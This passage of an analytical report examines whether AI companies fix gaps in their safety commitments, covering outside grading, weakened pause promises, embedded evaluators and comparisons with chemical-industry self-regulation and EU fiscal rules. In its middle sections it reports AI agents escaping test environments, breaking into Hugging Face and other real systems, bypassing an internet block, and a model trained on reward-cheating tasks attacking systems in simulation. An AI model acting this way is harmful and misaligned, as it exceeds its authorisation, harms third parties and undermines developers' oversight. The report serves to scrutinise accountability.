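The gaps in the top row of the table are hard to blame on a lack of knowledge. Only Anthropic described a senior executive with clear responsibility for risk, and only G42, from the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management committee for it. Banks have long had such arrangements, and a large technology company could copy them if it wanted to, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. In the bottom row, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, so the necessary methods may not exist yet. That fits the argument of Chayes and Chayes.

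SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, so G42's rank is not fully independent evidence. The study's grades are also based only on documents, and a company may do less than it writes down, or far more. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though its framework promised to share test results.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and parts of both became weaker. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it might share documents with them. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". Google replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the changes.

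xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of its hacking abilities, and the final framework came out without them the next month. The study doesn't show that xAI removed them for that reason. Either way, xAI redefined the shortfall.

Frameworks can improve in one respect while getting weaker in another. By July 2026, Google's framework also covered manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and the use of models inside the company. A single grade for the whole document can hide changes in both directions. The July reviewers noticed, though, that four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, and they advised Anthropic and Google to reverse the change.

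### Three years of transparency scores

The longest series of grades comes from a team led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The team's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, models and effects. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

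The 21-point rise in the first year is probably the best evidence that grading can lead companies to fix gaps. The first two editions used the same indicators, so the rise did not come from easier questions. Companies also prepared their own reports for the 2024 edition, which encouraged them to disclose more. But a company may also have used its report to point out information that the graders would otherwise have missed, which would raise its score without any new disclosure.

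Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall in the average score in 2025 as a decline in transparency. This is partly misleading, because the graders made several indicators harder that year, so a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. They also added four companies, which scored 14 to 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 50, so adding them explains roughly half of the fall from 58.

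Still, seven of the nine companies graded in both years scored lower in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Rankings are a fairer guide than scores, since the harder questions applied to every company. Among six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

Only IBM and Writer improved their scores in 2025, and IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history. Both sell mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM found that such companies disclosed considerably more than the rest. A bank that builds a service on another company's model wants to know what is in it, so IBM may have disclosed information as much for its customers as for the index's graders.

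Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. A company that expects a bad grade can leave the graders to search for the evidence themselves, with no obvious penalty.

### Does a bad grade change anything?

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks outside grading does lead AI companies to fix gaps. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the institute's AI Safety Index more seriously, and that four of the five American companies now answered its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025), called the responses "a win for transparency". Seven months later the figure was still four out of five, because Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped.

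Tegmark also cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Google gave his institute details of the policy, but by July only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. The institute has an interest in showing that its grades matter, though it could have claimed much more than it did.

There are good reasons to expect grades to have some effect. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a measure, its rivals can no longer easily call the measure impractical. They also cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A detailed grade also shows a company exactly what to fix, which matters if vague wording is the problem, as Chayes and Chayes often found.

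If companies were responding mainly to the graders, though, their progress should match the graders' advice. In July the Future of Life Institute praised Google for adding new subjects to its framework and Meta for paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The institute had not recommended either change to that company in its December list, and in July it repeated advice that was on the list. It does not say when each change happened, so some may predate the advice.

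Legal deadlines may explain why companies' frameworks were fuller in 2026. These deadlines make it even harder to tell how much influence the graders had, because graders and lawmakers wanted many of the same things. A company could also be responding to both, since its lawyers may use a published grade to find the weakest part of a framework before a regulator reads it.

To separate these effects, graders could assess a group of similar companies, publish the results for half of them, and give the other half their results privately. If the first group then improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. But there are fewer than ten leading companies, so one unusual company could decide the result.

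Until someone runs such a test, fixes that no law required are the best evidence. Meta's answers to the survey are a good example, because a company can ignore a nonprofit's questions without legal risk. But the reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the dangers of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. The new managers may have answered because of the poor grade in December or because they were more willing to answer from the start.

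## Do AI companies fix the gaps they report themselves?

It is harder for a company to dismiss a gap that it has described in public, along with the fix, than a grade from a nonprofit whose standard it never accepted. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of these self-reported gaps within weeks, mostly after their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. They were worse at keeping promises meant to restrain them before anything went wrong.

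The table lists the main cases as they stood in late November 2026.

| Gap admitted | Remedy promised | Latest condition | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people | 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, for research on the problem | Team dissolved in May 2024, reportedly without the computing power | Nobody outside OpenAI |
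| Anthropic, September 2023: safeguards may not keep up with its models | A pause in training if they don't | Promise dropped in February 2026 | Anyone who compares the texts |
| Anthropic, from February 2026: weak points in security, safeguards and oversight | Public goals, most with dates | Most finished goals declared achieved, one retired | Mostly Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic, July 2026: its models entered real systems during tests | Better containment and monitoring | Tests running again by 31 August, some training still paused then | METR, which is reviewing the incidents |
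| OpenAI, July 2026: its agents attacked another company | Stronger safeguards on training | Largest run restarted on 28 August, new incident and second pause in September | METR, in part |
| Both, September 2026: outsiders see too little | Evaluators with access like an employee's | At Anthropic since October, on narrower terms at OpenAI since November | The evaluators |

### A fifth of the computing power

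In July 2023 OpenAI said it had no way to control an AI system much more intelligent than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to solve the problem within four years, and promised that 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go to this work.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. These anonymous sources from a disbanded team are not neutral, but OpenAI appears never to have published figures contradicting them.

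The promise was also almost impossible to check, because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it owned or whether the researchers would get their share early or late. In principle, it could still keep the promise by July 2027 through other staff who work on the same problem. This would take much less than 20% of its current computing power, because the pledge was based on what OpenAI had in 2023. If, hypothetically, its computing power has grown tenfold since then, the pledge now amounts to 2% of the total. But the team was asking for chips in 2023 and 2024, when any it used were unavailable for OpenAI's products.

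### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, addressed a possible future gap, in which its models became dangerous faster than the company could secure them. PC Gamer quotes the framework's remedy, a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

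Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as a demanding security standard from the research institute RAND, became recommendations for the whole industry. According to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. Anthropic also added Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a public list of safety goals.

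Anthropic's main reason was competition from its rivals. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost. The argument is that if Anthropic stopped and the others carried on, the world would have the same dangerous models and one fewer careful developer among the leading companies.

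Critics said Anthropic had broken its word. According to the essay, many now expect some effort from the company, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The essay also raises the question of why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

Downs and colleagues would say that a promise this costly was always likely to fail without enforcement. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and a promise to stop is only tested when stopping is expensive. Anthropic withdrew the promise without publicly invoking it, so nobody can say whether the company would have kept it. By the definitions used here, Anthropic redefined the shortfall. If a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards, the old text would have treated this as a gap and required the company to stop, but the new text may only require it to report a risk.

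Other companies had loosened their wording earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google and Meta attached conditions to their promises the same year. Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weaker pause commitments at all four companies as "moving the goalposts". It adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

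Simmons found that governments broke their promise on payments more often when their neighbours broke theirs. Pause commitments seem to have weakened in a similar way, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made theirs depend on what rivals do.

### Seven goals closed, five still open

Anthropic calls its new list of goals the Frontier Safety Roadmap and keeps a dated log of changes to it. The table shows the status of the goals on 24 November 2026.

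| Goal | Due | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | Not given | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | Not given | Done on 29 March, no further goal set |
| Mock up an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved |
| Check that outputs come from the right model | Not given | Working prototype |
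| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Not given | Done by 8 July |
| Build automated attack testing better than its bug bounties | 1 January 2027 | Done early |
| Check training and models against Claude's "constitution" | Not given | Partly done, then retired |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all important AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
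| Propose rules for embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Publish options for targeting the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

None of the open goals was overdue. Anthropic had closed seven others and counted six of them (86%) as at least broadly achieved. No outsider appears to have confirmed that any of the six was achieved, although anyone can read the policy roadmap and judge whether it qualifies as one.

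The automated attack testing has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic built a system that looks for ways past the filters meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons. It then compared the system with people who had tried the same thing for rewards between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic designed, ran and scored the test itself, but it plans to publish more detail.

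Anthropic made less progress on the secure research environment. In May it postponed the deadline by four and a half months to free resources for its wider security work. In October it said it had built prototypes but had not focused on matching physical security because it had prioritised other work. An auditor might have recorded the project as partly implemented.

The retired goal concerned the constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. Anthropic had tested its arguments for the models' safety less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running one check on its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Stopping the routine check may well have been a sensible use of staff time, but outsiders cannot verify the reason.

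In July Anthropic also changed its promise to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. The 90 days now start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can mean a longer wait. The goal on pace is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing its reasons for deciding not to make a proposal.

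Still, the log is more open than most of the systems governments use. NATO let its Prague list lapse without formally closing it, whereas anyone can see what Anthropic postponed in May and retired in October. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can also read an unredacted version. Anthropic says that since April the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

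### Models in other people's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it took another four days to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Both companies reported their gaps, but they found them only because of someone else's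 announcement.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, explains what went wrong. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake, and Anthropic had largely relied on that access being blocked. Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models. They may have explained away signs that the systems they encountered were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

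Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly paused its own. It restarted its own tests after adding several protections, including a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. It restarted the outside tests after asking every organisation involved to commit to a list of safe practices. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing practice tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some practice tasks were still on hold until a person reviewed them or a better monitor was ready.

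The same post describes a larger effort, in which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new features. This took substantial resources, but it began in April, so it was not a response to the July disclosures. Most teams had met the effort's goals by early summer. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

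For about a month in the spring, Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its practice tasks. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks, such as ways for a model to earn its reward by cheating, and put the faulty tasks back only after fixing them. To learn whether such faults matter, it later deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that cheating in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. But it concentrated faulty tasks in one model's training, so it can't show how much fixing the tasks in the spring achieved.

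In a later analysis, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not indicated problems this severe. It has since added direct tests for the behaviour, including one that a model can complete only by going outside the permitted targets.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed another gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters against biological weapons did not cover these contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic cites the set of protections that includes these filters as an example of its policy working well. The public heard about the gap four months after it ended. There was a good reason to fix the gap before announcing it, since an earlier announcement would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it, but the delay also meant that nobody outside the company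 could press for a quicker fix.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

The next known escape came on 20 September, 23 days after the restart. An agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government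 websites.

A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The September incident suggests that the August repairs didn't cover every way out. It also suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop. In August it paused for a fixed time, but in September it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Pause commitments used to set similar conditions in advance, whereas OpenAI set this one after the incident and will decide for itself when it has been met. No outsider appears to have confirmed that the additional safeguards exist.

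### Has anyone outside checked the repairs?

Outsiders have examined the incidents more closely than the fixes. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

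The closest thing to a check on OpenAI's fixes is an exercise in which METR tried to find weaknesses in the company's monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's mention of the exercise in November. There was only preliminary agreement on a broader exercise.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, but its findings don't appear to be public yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report METR published in November is separate from that investigation.

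METR has published reviews of two other parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

METR had much more information for the other review, including private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither a survey nor a document search like the one by Wang and her co-authors could have produced that finding.

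A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He thought the redactions were right because the details could help others go faster too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

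### How much access is "employee-like"?

In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its first such team 33 days later, and OpenAI its programme after 65 days.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff or time | Main limits |
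|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Redactions in a few defined areas |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may redact confidential information |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | One training run, on agreed terms |
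| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its assessments. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the METR team has office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and can publish without prior approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can describe the kind of material Anthropic removes and say whether it agrees with the removal. This comes close to what Amodei promised, and METR can confirm it, so the gap in access is largely fixed.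 It is too early to judge the results, because METR's published reviews came from separate, earlier arrangements.

Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic also calls an embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work if they have other significant business with the company being evaluated.

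OpenAI's programme is further from its promise. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November and linked it to September's White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls only for independent assessment of a company's controls, which is easier to provide than the access an employee has.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the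 approved list.

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The public would at least learn that something was missing, because Apollo may report any refusal to confirm and describe the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe those limits an essential part of the deal.

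Thezvi welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which would normally be the main question when the Pentagon or NATO reviews a shortfall. OpenAI may still move closer to its promise. It and Transluce, which described the pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, intend to run a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

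### What people said on their way out

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, and he had also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. In passages that thezvi quotes, he argues that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection against ordinary human error. In three and a half years and 12 major launches, he had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on the safety of aircraft, reactors or the financial system.

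This shortfall would be fairly easy to fix, because such people exist and OpenAI could hire them. His other complaint is harder to address. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make much more capable models behave well when unobserved, and that money and effort alone won't solve this.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Another employee defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from their use, saying this is how the industry would discover that going further was too dangerous. Both spoke for themselves, and OpenAI itself does not appear to have answered Robinson.

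OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

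Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who saw three colleagues dismissed may be less frank with the assessors. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to withdraw it quietly.

Staff departures may also have prompted one of the fixes. CNBC reports that Amodei wrote his September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so losing several at once over safety puts them under pressure that defence ministries rarely face.

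### Whose idea was it to stop?

No court or regulator ordered any of these pauses. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release, and Anthropic held back new features for security reasons. Wang and her co-authors found that companies did well mostly on promises that were easy to keep, so the pauses are better behaviour than one would have expected from the companies' scores.

But the fixes were also in the companies' own interest. A business customer will hesitate to give an agent access to its systems if the agent might break into someone else's, and incidents like these bring lawsuits. In the earlier decision rule, the attack on Hugging Face raised B, the company's own benefit from the fix, above the cost, but only after other organisations had been harmed.

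Anthropic's work in the spring is stronger evidence of restraint, because it began before the company knew that its models had harmed anyone. But Anthropic was protecting itself, because it had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It also had not publicly promised to freeze its practice tasks or move 150 engineers, so a count of kept commitments would leave out both steps.

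Both companies that paused had already weakened their written promises to do so, so the promises probably did not cause the pauses. The promises might have mattered more if they had applied earlier. A firm rule to stop training when containment fails a test could have led OpenAI to check its test environment before its agents found the way out.

The September pledge on evaluators probably had some effect, although Anthropic had already been working with METR for months. It gave people inside OpenAI a standard to hold the company to. In the week he left, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already promised more, and wrote that nobody had a good answer.

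## Do penalties change what gets fixed and what gets admitted?

No regulator ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to pause, so we can't tell from their pauses what the threat of a fine would have added. Other industries offer better evidence, because researchers can compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that didn't. In the American chemical industry, members of a voluntary scheme without penalties cut pollution no faster than other companies, although the scheme may have prevented accidents. But authorities often fail to impose penalties, and people who fear them may hide shortfalls.

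### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code that every member had to accept.

King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the code contained over 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. For example, it required companies to keep reducing their waste without specifying how much, and a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron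 fist".

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. To add up different chemicals, King and Lenox divided each one's emissions by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and counted a facility as dirtier than its peers if it emitted more than predicted.

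Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme, which is the reverse of the usual selection effect. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain, because membership offered them some protection from critics and lawsuits.

After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. In two of the four main comparisons, they improved more slowly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year at company level. The other two compared each company or facility with itself over time, and the difference there could have been due to chance. Those two depend on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so they provide little evidence about long-standing members.

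King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The table shows their four models' estimates of how much faster emissions fell from 1990 onwards, in percentage points a year.

| Model | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, compared with each other | 11 | 2 |
| Companies, each compared with itself | 12 | 1 |
| Facilities, compared with each other | 13 | 6 |
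| Facilities, each compared with itself | 19 | 11 |

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up more among non-members than among members in every model. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure at companies that hadn't joined. If so, the programme helped clean up the industry without making its own members do more.

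Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were in 1990. They may also have improved in ways that emissions data don't capture. The models of members' relative performance explain less than 7% of the variation in improvement, partly because a factory's emissions tend to drop suddenly when it installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

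### Fewer accidents, at least

Responsible Care looks much better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

To account for companies' reasons for joining, the researchers used the pressure each company faced from pollution regulators. They assumed this pressure made a company more likely to join but did not otherwise affect accidents. If the pressure also made managers more careful in general, the resulting estimate is too high. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Even that reduction implied savings of $180 million a year.

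The earlier decision rule suggests why a promise might work for accidents but not for emissions. B, the company's own benefit from the fix, is larger for safety because an explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A manager who already wants to prevent explosions may only need to learn how others do it, and the trade association ran many workshops for that purpose.

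The programme also seems to have achieved its founders' main goal. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion, even if the underlying problem stays the same.

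### Did outside certification help?

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to its critics by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to have its Responsible Care system certified by a third party.

King and Lenox had hoped such checks would let the programme "achieve its promise". In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) reported that most studies of self-regulation had found little measurable improvement among participants, but that some programmes with monitoring and certification had done better.

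Certification does not seem to have helped Responsible Care. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after the certification requirement with the change at other companies' plants. They found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

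These results don't rule out a small effect, which could be hidden by normal variation in factory emissions. But they are a reason not to expect much from outside checks alone. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for reducing waste without establishing that the waste went down. The audits promised in the White House accord of September 2026 have the same limitation.

King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful schemes need clear, impartial evaluation and a way to discipline members, through either pressure groups or the threat of government regulation. The nuclear power industry's safety body had both. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the industry also had few companies and little competition between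 them, so its success can't be attributed to the regulator alone.

None of this evidence tests penalties directly. Responsible Care members and the companies outside it were subject to the same pollution laws, and neither group faced a penalty for ignoring the code. The comparison shows that the promise to follow the code did little to cut emissions beyond the effect of those laws, but it doesn't show that expelling a few members would have changed the result.

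### Inspections and threats

A closer test comes from Short and Toffel's 2010 study of American factories that promised their environmental regulator to look for their own violations under the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to follow through if inspectors often visited them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

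In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky sums this up as "regulators' watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". A company that makes a commitment under threat may mainly want to end the threat, and signing often ends it. But Ruvinsky also quotes a scholar who says there is plenty of evidence that big penalties improve compliance.

In the decision rule, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size, so doubling either one doubles the expected penalty, pF. Short and Toffel's result suggests that the two are not equivalent in practice, and that a regulator with a fixed budget might do better to hire inspectors than to threaten larger fines. But the inspectors in their study were enforcing a law with penalties, and a visitor with no power to report violations might have had much less influence.

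### The fines that never came

EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The EU can fine a country that uses the euro for staying above the limit and doing too little to reduce its deficit, but appears never to have collected such a fine. In November 2003 finance ministers declined to move France and Germany closer to sanctions, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

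After the euro crisis, the EU tried to make fines for breaking its budget rules almost automatic. A fine proposed by the European Commission would stand unless a large majority of governments voted it down. The first real test came in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their deficit targets. The Commission recommended cancelling the fines, and the governments agreed. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered "because it is France" when a journalist asked him that year why France had been allowed more time to reduce its deficit.

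Spain could have been fined up to 0.2% of its GDP, or roughly €2 billion. If its government thought there was a 1 in 50 chance of having to pay that much, the expected fine was €40 million. Meeting its 2015 deficit target would have taken nearly €10 billion in spending cuts or higher taxes. Even if the fine had been certain, it would have been much smaller than that, although it would have embarrassed the government at home.

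Leniency is understandable in such cases because a fine makes a deficit larger, and ministers who vote for one know that their own country may be fined later. In 2024 the EU cut the maximum fine to 0.05% of GDP for every six months, partly in the hope that governments would be more willing to impose a smaller one.

The EU has been stricter about false figures. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. Misreporting is easier to punish than a deficit, since a government can blame a recession for a deficit but not easily for false figures.

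### Making it safe to own up

Penalties can also do harm by discouraging people from admitting mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. They told their own airline, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

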